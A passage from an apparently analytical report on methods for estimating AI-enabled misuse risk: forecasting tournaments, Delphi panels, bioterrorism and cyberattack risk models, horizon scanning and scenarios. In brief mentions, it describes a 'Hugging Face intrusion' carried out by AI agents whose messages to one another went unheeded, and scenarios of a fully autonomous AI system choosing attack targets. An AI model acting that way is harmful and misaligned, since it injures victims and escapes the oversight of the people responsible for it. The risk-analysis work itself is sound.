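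By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, including the mathematics Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

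In biology, too, software improved faster than forecasters expected, while practical work went worse than they expected. A few questions about climate technology and one laboratory trial are not much evidence for a general rule, but they are a reason to consider the digital and physical steps separately when forecasting an AI-enabled attack.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still did not beat assuming that trends would continue.

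People's accuracy on the 38 near-term questions had almost no correlation with how much danger they saw in the rest of the century. The organisers had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust, but the hundredfold disagreement about extinction remains unresolved.

### Comparison with the Delphi panel

The Delphi panel in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks over five years. The 2025 biological forecast covers a single year, so comparing them requires an assumption about the other four. If the yearly chance stayed at 1.5 per cent throughout, the chance of at least one epidemic in five years would be

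1 − (1 − 0.015)⁵ = 7.3 per cent.

At the starting figure of 0.3 per cent a year, it would be 1.5 per cent. Even the higher result is about a third of the Delphi figure, but the two panels answered different questions.

| Feature | Delphi panel | 2025 biological forecast | Likely effect on the Delphi figure, relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks of every kind | Epidemics | Raises it |
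| Death threshold | More than 1 million | More than 100,000 | Lowers it |
| Other ways to qualify | Over 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm | None | Raises it |
| Part played by AI | People must use it to cause the harm | The epidemic need not involve it | Lowers it |
| Way of combining answers | Mean | Median | Probably raises it |

The power law for disasters gives a rough idea of how much the death threshold matters. If α is 0.5, epidemics above a million deaths are about a third as frequent as those above 100,000, and the 7.3 per cent becomes 2.3 per cent. If α is 1, the figure becomes 0.7 per cent. Engineered disease would then explain only a small part of the 21 per cent, even if the Delphi panel shared the biological forecasters' views. The rest would have to come from other weapons, financial losses and a few very high answers that raised the mean.

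A few high forecasts could also raise the mean well above the median in forecasts of disease. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast for the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. These figures imply a mean of at least 0.33 per cent, and it could be several times higher if some of the top quarter gave figures well above 1 per cent.

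Both results can therefore be accurate summaries of what their panels believed. The biological forecast is more useful for planning against epidemics because it concerns a defined event.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third is personal judgement,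 which produced very different estimates in the tournament. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38 per cent.

A good track record would not settle which forecasters to believe, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

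Those enormous numbers depend on the set-up, in which only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. A test made up entirely of rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance was one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be below 5 per cent. The harder problem is that skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to engineered epidemics, and testing forecasts on epidemics themselves would take far too long. It would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to reject a constant yearly risk of 1.5 per cent at the same level of confidence.

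Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because worried people may be overrepresented among forecasters, as they may have been on the Delphi panel. The logarithmic score also infinitely penalizes anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor further argue that a government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a probability nobody can explain is not such a reason.

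Their objection is to forecasts of extinction, and it is weaker for some kinds of misuse. Forecasters can use decades of records on cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this with biology, where the number of sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, so experts have to reason about events that have not occurred. Some of the tournament's participants wanted to count suspected or attempted uses of biological weapons, but most counted only confirmed cases that met a question's threshold, which usually left them with a base rate of zero.

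Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. Calling a risk "negligible" or saying that limits on AI development would increase it is also a claim about the future, and probabilities would make it clearer how far people disagree. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and so had a professional interest in the answer. The point is still fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that such limits would probably increase the risk, and that is hard to know if the risk itself is unknowable.

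Hickman also values how forecasts change as news arrives. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34 per cent chance in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened, while some commentators were still dismissing the idea. This was a success, but Hickman chose the example knowing the outcome. The invasion also followed visible preparations, such as troops gathering at the border, whereas a small group making a pathogen might give no such signs.

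Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, accepts much of the criticism but would ask experts for more numbers. A single probability hides how much an expert does not know, so he proposes dividing 100 per cent among evidence that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), evidence that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). The ordinary probability is then *C* / (*C* + *N*). An expert who says 1.5 per cent might be confident that a catastrophe is unlikely (*C* = 1.5, *N* = 98.5, *I* = 0) or might hardly know (*C* = 0.15, *N* = 9.85, *I* = 90).

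Knowing which of these an expert meant would help a government decide whether to fund more research. It would help less in choosing between threats, because almost any poorly understood threat would have a high share of ignorance. Lohn admits that the new numbers, like the old ones, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice giving the new ones.

How accurate a probability needs to be depends on the cost of acting on it. In the scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, the 2025 experts thought the two safeguards would lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year, not counting the value of the lives saved. A package costing $1 billion a year would be worthwhile even if the experts had overstated its effect eightfold, but at $8 billion a small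 overestimate could reverse the decision. Checking orders for genetic material is probably closer to the lower cost. The first safeguard would also require restricting the release of open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as an example of a costly policy. The case for that restriction depends much more on estimates that nobody can yet verify.

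## Models that turn evidence into estimates of deaths and losses

An expert who puts the chance of an epidemic at 1 per cent may be unable to say which facts would change the figure. A risk model splits the judgement into parts, so anyone who rejects one part can replace it and recalculate. The basic formula multiplies four quantities:

expected annual harm = *N* × *F* × *P* × *H*.

*N* is the number of people or groups able to mount an attack, *F* is the average number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average harm from a successful attempt. When attacks are rare, *F* is close to the share of those people or groups that try in a given year.

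The formula is easiest to follow for ordinary cybercrime. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses illustrative figures of 500,000 attempts a year (*N* × *F*), a 20 per cent success rate and a loss of 550,000 dollars per success. Multiplying these gives losses of 55 billion dollars a year. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 30 per cent, losses would triple to 165 billion.

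These inputs come from dividing up an estimate of 500 billion dollars for all cybercrime. Other inputs would fit the total equally well, so a model can match past losses and still be a poor guide to what AI could add. With 250,000 attempts and a 40 per cent success rate, for example, losses would still be 55 billion dollars, but AI could multiply the success rate by at most 2.5 instead of 5.

### A lone attacker and an epidemic

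Righetti (2025) applies the same approach to biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. The attacker is a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The outcome is an epidemic of an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people. That threshold is a tenth of the lowest one in the forecasting studies.

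Righetti divides the world's potential attackers into three groups by education, and estimates four inputs for each. Two further inputs are the same for everyone: *E*, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic of that size, and *D*, the average number of deaths if it does. Then

annual probability ≈ *E* × (sum over the groups of *A* × *L* × *O* × *R*),

expected annual deaths = annual probability × *D*.

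In the table, an arrow shows how an input changes in Righetti's main AI scenario. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: people who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
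| *O*: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 → 0.06 in a million | 0.01 → 0.02 in a million |

*E* is 20 per cent and *D* is 2.5 million deaths, with or without AI.

The scenario assumes two test results. In a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 STEM graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In a separate test, judges rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a gain of 10 percentage points is very unlikely for the models of mid-2025, so the scenario describes a more capable system.

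*O* stays the same despite the better plans. Righetti reasons that people who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are probably less able than those who don't, and assumes that this roughly cancels AI's help with planning.

### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of the number of potential attackers has the best evidence. American universities produce about 435,000 STEM graduates a year. Righetti counts 25 years of graduates, assumes that 60 per cent could afford a laboratory, and multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. This gives 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

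To estimate laboratory success, he combines interviews and survey answers with evidence on how long people persist. He estimates that about a third of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. If that is right, an AI system that helped only very patient novices would add little to the risk.

The other inputs rely on historical base rates and reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the one in question. The rates vary widely with the choice of reference class. For *O*, one database records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded (21 per cent). Another count covers 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired an agent (57 per cent). Righetti also looks at crimes unrelated to biology. Of 23 elaborate high-value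 robberies, 18 succeeded, but of 32 plots to kill an American president since the Second World War, only two even injured the target.

These comparisons are consistent with almost any figure from 6 to 78 per cent. Righetti's text uses 50 per cent for novices who have already succeeded in the laboratory, while the main tables use 26 per cent. The main tables also label *O* as the share of people caught or stopped, but an earlier table in the report gives the same figures as the share who succeed, and the calculation here uses that meaning. Using 50 per cent instead of 26 would raise the probability in the AI scenario to nearly 2 per cent a year.

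Willingness to attack is even harder to estimate, because nobody is known to have carried out this kind of attack. Righetti uses Rose Hadshar's database of past plots, in which she found about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one. He divides these two cases by 200 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year), which gives 0.01 per million person-years. For comparison, he also uses assassination attempts on American presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The 400 million figure is puzzling, because Americans have lived roughly 19 billion person-years since 1945, and dividing by that total would make the rate about fifty times lower.

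Public records also miss plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. Only about eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

Righetti calculates *E* by multiplying three judgements: a 40 per cent chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80 per cent chance that it spreads. The product is 16 per cent, which he rounds up to 20 per cent. He withholds most of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking an input that scales the whole result.

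### Recomputing the answer

The full report estimates that AI raises the annual probability from 0.15 per cent to about 1.0 per cent and adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and about 10,000 additional expected deaths a year.

The figures in the web summary differ from those in the full report by more than rounding. The summary puts the damage at $120 billion, or $12 million per death, while Righetti values a life at $8.75 million in the full report. The summary's percentages match the median answers of the 11 people who reviewed the model, although it presents them as the author's conclusion. Righetti must have finished the full report after mid-September 2025, because it cites a preprint from then, but the summary has no date, so it is unclear which version is current.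 The full report is the better one to use because it includes the inputs, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

For biologists without AI, the inputs give

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 = 0.0060 releases a year.

STEM graduates add 0.0016 and the third group 0.0005, for a total of 0.0081 releases a year, or about one every 120 years. Multiplying by *E* gives an annual probability of 0.16 per cent. In the AI scenario, the three groups contribute 0.0121, 0.0343 and 0.0104 releases a year, and the annual probability is 1.14 per cent. Both results are close to the published ones, which come from simulations. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, but STEM graduates account for 60 per cent with AI because there are so many of them.

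The next table shows the results of changing a few inputs at a time. The last two rows use the ends of Righetti's 90 per cent range for biologists' willingness to attack.

| Inputs | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Published inputs, no AI | 0.16% |
| Only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises, to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success rises in every group, but willingness does not | 0.69% |
| Full AI scenario | 1.14% |
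| No AI, biologists' willingness 0.03 in a million | 0.05% |
| No AI, biologists' willingness 3 in a million | 1.25% |

Only about a third of the total increase comes from more STEM graduates succeeding in the laboratory, which is what the trial would measure. The rest depends on Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would try once success seemed more likely. Both assumptions are plausible, but an uplift trial of STEM graduates could not confirm them.

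Changing only the assumed willingness of biologists shifts the baseline risk by a factor of more than 20, which is more than AI shifts it in the full scenario. It also changes AI's estimated effect. The AI scenario multiplies the risk by 17 with the lower willingness figure but by less than 3 with the higher one, because so much of the danger would already come from people who need little help. Better laboratory trials would not reduce this uncertainty, but intelligence agencies might be able to, since they know of plots that never became public.

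The reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, chose their own inputs and could then override the result. Their median estimate of the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This is only weak confirmation, because they had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning. Righetti also took some of his evidence from the 2025 biological forecasting survey, so the survey and the model are not independent either.

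### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has built the most elaborate models of losses from AI-assisted hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Two concern sabotage of critical infrastructure. The model for each scenario multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success to estimate annual losses in dollars.

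To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide an attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting in, running malicious code and spreading through the network. The attacker has to complete every step, so

*P* = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*sₙ* | *sₙ*₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of completing a step after completing the one before. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, explains the advantage of this division. If one step rarely succeeds without AI, developers can test whether a new model makes that particular step easier.

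Murray and colleagues first used police data, company reports and case studies to estimate each input, assuming AI gives attackers negligible help. They then asked how the inputs would change if AI could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered this for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Each expert gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They did this for ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, making 50 judgements each per round.

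Human experts could not do this for all nine scenarios, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts for the rest. They combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. In this network, the inputs depend on AI's benchmark scores, so a higher score can change many inputs at once.

The last stage is Monte Carlo simulation, which Righetti also uses. A computer randomly picks a value for each input from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the estimated losses.

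With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. No single input explained the increases. Assuming that AI could complete all the benchmark tasks raised the estimates further. AI systems have improved so much since October 2025 that this assumption may now be the more relevant one, but nobody appears to have published updated estimates.

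The simulated experts are the weakest part of the method. Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total losses, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. If the nine human experts are more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

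In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the losses. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, and this can lower an average even if the best guess stays the same. For inputs such as damage, the researchers calculated the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

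If an attack's most likely cost is 1 million dollars and the range runs from 0.2 to 20 million, the mean is 4 million. If the range is instead 0.5 to 2 million, the mean falls to 1.1 million, even though the estimate of the most likely cost is the same. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise against using their figures directly for decisions.

Even the baseline has gaps, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), no public source has complete figures for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Finance is a frequent target and has strong reasons to keep records, so the figures for other industries may well be less complete.

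### Rare disasters and the average

For catastrophic misuse, the rare simulation runs with enormous losses matter more than the typical ones. The recomputed inputs for Righetti's model give about 4,100 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,400 with it. The published figures, 2,000 and 14,000, are about half as large, apparently because they are the medians of the simulated results. Each run already multiplies deaths by their probability, so the expected number of deaths is the mean across all runs rather than the median.

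If the results follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of deaths forms a bell curve, Righetti's published ranges imply means of roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, four times the headline figure. This conversion is rough, but a government that used the medians as averages would clearly underestimate the danger.

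The size of the worst epidemics matters as much. Righetti bases *D* on natural epidemics, and most of the estimates he compares put the average between 1 and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4–1.1 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on events so rare that centuries of records contain few examples, and an epidemic caused by an engineered virus might not resemble any of them.

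Murray and colleagues think their models handle such extremes poorly too. They asked experts for ranges around an average, and people find it hard to include a remote chance of huge damage in such a range. An average also doesn't show whether a catastrophe is possible. A steady loss of 1 billion dollars a year and a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of losing 200 billion have the same expected cost, but only the second could pass the Delphi study's financial threshold.

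Some developers define catastrophe by the size of a single event. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI's definition covers events that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. To apply such a definition, a company needs the probability of an event that large, which none of the nine cyber models was designed to estimate.

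### Inputs that move together

Multiplying separate estimates is valid only if each one takes the others into account. A person skilled and persistent enough to make a virus is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. Righetti therefore raised *O* above his estimate for ordinary novices, using judgement instead of a formal correction. Willingness to try is also linked to the chance of success, since someone who expects to fail after a year's work has little reason to start.

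His tests show how much this second link could matter. If only laboratory success among STEM graduates rises, to 10 per cent, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only their willingness rises, to 1 in a million, the median stays below 33,000. If both rise to these levels, it exceeds 100,000.

Errors in the inputs can also be correlated. Suppose each of six inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be within a factor of about 15 (3^√6) of the true value. If every input is too pessimistic for the same reason, the product could be too high by a factor of 729 (3⁶). Righetti's estimate falls somewhere between these two cases, because several of its inputs draw on the same survey and many of the same interviews.

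### Attackers who change their plans

Both models treat people's behaviour as a fixed rate, but attackers respond to what defenders do. Suppose every attacker uses a route with a 10 per cent chance of success, and a second route has an 8 per cent chance. In a model that covers only the first route, blocking it removes the whole risk. But the attackers could switch to the second, and the risk would then fall by only a fifth.

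Cybercriminals change their methods. Cl0p, a ransomware group, used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. Murray and colleagues expect to have to revise and replace their models because of such changes. Their models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have full access to AI's dangerous abilities, and both choices push the estimates upwards. The first successful attack might also change later ones, by prompting governments to tighten controls or inspiring imitators.

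The formula fits misuse by states badly, because there are few comparable cases and a yearly rate cannot capture how a government's decision to attack depends on its rivals and leaders. Righetti excludes states and groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo's weapons team, so his result covers only part of the biological risk. The SaferAI models include state espionage, but no researcher could run a realistic trial with a hostile intelligence service.

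Multiplying a baseline rate by the uplift from AI also doesn't work for an attack that nobody has yet attempted, because the baseline is zero and so the result is always zero. Someone has to invent a starting rate, which then becomes the most important number in the model. An AI-enabled coup has this problem, and there is also no agreed way to convert its main harm, the loss of political freedom, into deaths or dollars.

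### Choosing between methods

The limits of models do not make direct guesses better. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019) concluded that no single method is best. Beard and colleagues published a version of the review as a book chapter in 2024, covering 67 published estimates of 13 kinds of hazard. They judge methods by their rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy.

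Righetti's model is accessible because readers can recalculate it by hand or enter their own inputs in an online version. The cyber models are more rigorous about the steps of an attack, but they require so many judgements that the researchers used simulated experts for eight of the nine models. The extra detail is worth the effort only if the answers to the detailed questions are better than a direct answer to the main question, which nobody has shown for attacks of this kind.

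Both models give ranges, which are better than single numbers, but the ranges cover only the uncertainty that the modelers thought to include. Running a simulation 100,000 times reduces random error but cannot make up for the lack of past catastrophes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute raises this problem in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, where it introduces its reply to the review.

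For policy, these models are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting deaths. In Righetti's model, a measure that halved *O* in every group would halve the risk, whatever the true values of *E* and *D*. A measure that affected only STEM graduates would be harder to assess, because its benefit would depend on how much of the risk comes from them. Deciding how much to spend on either measure would require an estimate of the total harm, which is the model's least certain output.

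## Horizon scanning and scenario writing

A risk model can include only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Horizon scanning is a search for threats that people have overlooked or barely noticed, and scenarios describe how those threats could develop. Neither method produces a probability. The few checks on past exercises suggest that people can often identify the right kinds of threat years ahead, but are worse at judging when those threats will arrive and seldom find out what they missed.

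### How a horizon scan works

In *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) distinguish exploratory scans, which look for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scans, which follow a known issue to see whether it is growing. An exploratory scan could search for kinds of AI-enabled attack that nobody has listed, while an issue-centred scan could track how much of each hacking campaign AI carries out.

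The organisers first decide what question to answer, how far ahead to look, which places to cover and who will use the results. The US Forest Service tried scanning for issues in "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests. "AI misuse" is also too broad. A topic such as "new ways to disrupt hospitals with AI in the next five years" would be much easier to search for.

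The next step is to gather signals. People read research and news, go to conferences and question colleagues, while software can collect far more material from the internet. But most software depends on keywords, which are little help in finding a threat that has no name yet. Scanners often look for weak signals, which the International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes as pointers to new or poorly understood problems.

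A weak signal is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, one team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages to one another, but according to the company, the leaders who handled a later outage did not understand the significance of those messages.

The organisers then record where each item they have gathered came from and how credible it is, and group related items. This helps them avoid counting the same evidence several times, which could easily happen with the overlapping reports of the Mexican hack.

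Conservation scientists score issues using a variant of the Delphi method. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues, for a total of 50 to 125. Everyone scores them anonymously on a combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact. The organisers keep roughly twice as many as they need and ask each expert to investigate about five, usually outside the expert's own field, in the hope that the expert will have fewer preconceptions about them. The group then meets, discusses every issue and scores again, and the top 15 go into the published list.

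Wintle and colleagues found that participants in horizon scans drift towards problems that are important but already well known. One remedy is to ask everyone whether they have heard of each issue and drop the familiar ones. The resulting list is more original, but a place on it indicates novelty more than danger, so a government that planned only for the newest forms of misuse might neglect ordinary ransomware.

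### Checking a scan ten years later

The last step is to review the scan once enough time has passed. Researchers did this for 15 conservation issues identified in 2009. Ten years later, five had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had little effect.

The review found that 5 of the 15 listed issues had become important, or 11 on a generous count. This is a respectable result, because the issues were obscure when the experts chose them. In 2010, 77 per cent of the conservation organisations that researchers questioned had not heard of microplastics. But the review did not measure how many important issues the scan had missed, which matters more for catastrophic misuse, where a single omission could be disastrous.

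The International Science Council reviewed 79 publications on scanning and foresight and found only this one formal evaluation of a scan. William Sutherland led both the original exercise and the evaluation. His group published an unflattering result for four of the issues, so there is no obvious sign of bias, but one self-assessment in conservation is weak support for using the method on AI.

### From uncertain drivers to scenarios

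A scan produces a list of issues, and scenarios explore how those issues might combine. Scenario writers first list the drivers, the forces that could change the outcome, and judge how important and how uncertain each one is. Every scenario should include the drivers that are important but predictable, and the scenarios should differ in those that are important and uncertain.

Two uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give four combinations. Scenario writers check that each combination is internally consistent and describe how it could come about. They can then test policies against all four and choose early signs that would show which one is approaching. They usually want to keep the alternatives distinct, whereas Delphi studies are often used to bring opinions together.

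All figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals, water and power from AI-enabled cyberattacks. It assumes in every scenario that AI will get better at hacking. It does not know whether anyone will be able to download the best hacking models, or whether essential services will take days or months to fix software flaws.

The government is considering two measures. Customer checks would require AI companies to verify who uses their most capable models. With an offline fallback, the government would pay essential services to keep separate backups and practise working by hand. The last three columns give the total yearly cost in billions of dollars, including losses from attacks and the price of the measure.

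| Future | What happens | No new measure | Customer checks | Offline fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted models, quick repairs | Attacks are rare and services recover within hours | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Restricted models, slow repairs | Criminals pose as ordinary customers and disrupt some hospitals | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Open models, quick repairs | Attacks are constant but most fail | 10 | 11 | 10 |
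| Open models, slow repairs | Several cities lose essential services for weeks | 80 | 81 | 30 |

If the government looked only at the futures with restricted models, it would choose customer checks. They are almost useless if attackers can download an equally good model. The government can compare the measures by their regret, which is

regret = cost of the chosen measure − cost of the best measure in that future.

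The greatest regret from customer checks is 51 billion dollars (last row), compared with 4 billion dollars from the fallback (first row).

This comparison needs no probabilities, but a rough forecast would still help. Let *p* be the chance of the last future, and suppose all the remaining probability is on the first, where the fallback compares worst with customer checks. The fallback is still cheaper on average if 51*p* > 4(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above about 7 per cent. The government doesn't need to know whether *p* is 20 or 40 per cent, since its choice would be the same.

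Useful early warning signs would be measurable, such as how many months pass before a downloadable model matches the best restricted one at hacking, and how long hospitals typically take to install urgent security updates. If the first number fell while the second stayed high, the government would have reason to expect the worst of the four scenarios.

### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

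Advanced AI is a broad subject to cover with only two uncertainties. For its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, developed between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine. It kept factors that could change important decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each one into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.

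Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff examined pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they doubted that governments would otherwise give AI such priority. The four exclusions they describe would still leave 210 combinations. They used their own judgement to group the remainder into about ten stories, which they wrote year by year.

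Outside experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The centre says there were 20, though its appendix lists 18. The centre excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep the advice independent of commercial interests. The first drafts assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also possible, so the centre wrote both endings.

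One of the nine questions, on misuse, was whether the safeguards on companies' leading models and on biological design tools would prevent attacks causing more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage or a change of more than 3 per cent in election outcomes. The first two thresholds match those in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, but the third is far less severe. In one future, Decentralised Mayhem, cyber incidents help slow AI progress sharply, and in 2029 developers put unusually large amounts of computing power into closed models meant to counter AI-driven attacks.

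The centre believes that powerful open-weight models would radically increase the probability of large-scale misuse. It left out futures in which such models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because it thought the misuse cases more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number. (The notation beside this rule describes open models with inadequate safeguards, which is nearly the opposite case and presumably a slip.)

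Omitting the future in which powerful open models exist without misuse was a poor choice for anyone deciding whether to restrict these models. In that future, restrictions would do the most unnecessary harm, because they would deprive researchers and defenders of useful tools. A policymaker who read only the published scenarios would see misuse wherever there were powerful open models, and might mistake an editorial decision for a finding.

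### A Norwegian study of cyberattack

In a smaller project focused on misuse, *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti presented three scenarios at a conference in June 2026. They had searched two academic databases for work published from 2020 to 2025, found 305 records and kept 18 studies. From these they picked out weak signals, such as increasingly personalised phishing, and "wild cards", unlikely events with severe effects. They then interviewed specialists, including four in AI, about how plausible the scenarios were.

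The scenarios are built on two uncertainties: how sophisticated the attacker's AI tools are and how skilled the attacker is. In the first scenario, an unskilled criminal rents an AI ransomware service. In the second, state-backed hackers combine AI with a quantum computer to break encryption and sabotage power grids. In the third, a skilled criminal syndicate releases a fully autonomous AI system that chooses targets and coordinates attacks around the world.

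All three scenarios assume highly sophisticated tools, and two also assume highly skilled attackers. They therefore leave out half of the possibilities that the two uncertainties define. An organisation that prepared only for these scenarios could overlook a skilled hacker with a mediocre AI system, although that may be the more likely threat to a hospital with old equipment.

The interviews are a weak test because one of the four AI specialists had only a general knowledge of cybersecurity, and each interviewee used their own scale for plausibility.

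Helgeland and colleagues placed the autonomous attack in the "far future". A month after the conference, the Hugging Face intrusion showed that the autonomous part of the scenario was much closer than the study suggested, although it involved no criminal syndicate or worldwide campaign. Scanning academic papers is probably too slow for this subject, since the AI systems they describe may be several generations old by the time anyone reads about them.

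### The 2018 report as a test

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is old enough that its forecasts can be compared with later events. It began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". The 36 listed participants included specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and law. On the first day they heard presentations, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. Brundage and colleagues then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and other experts for comment.

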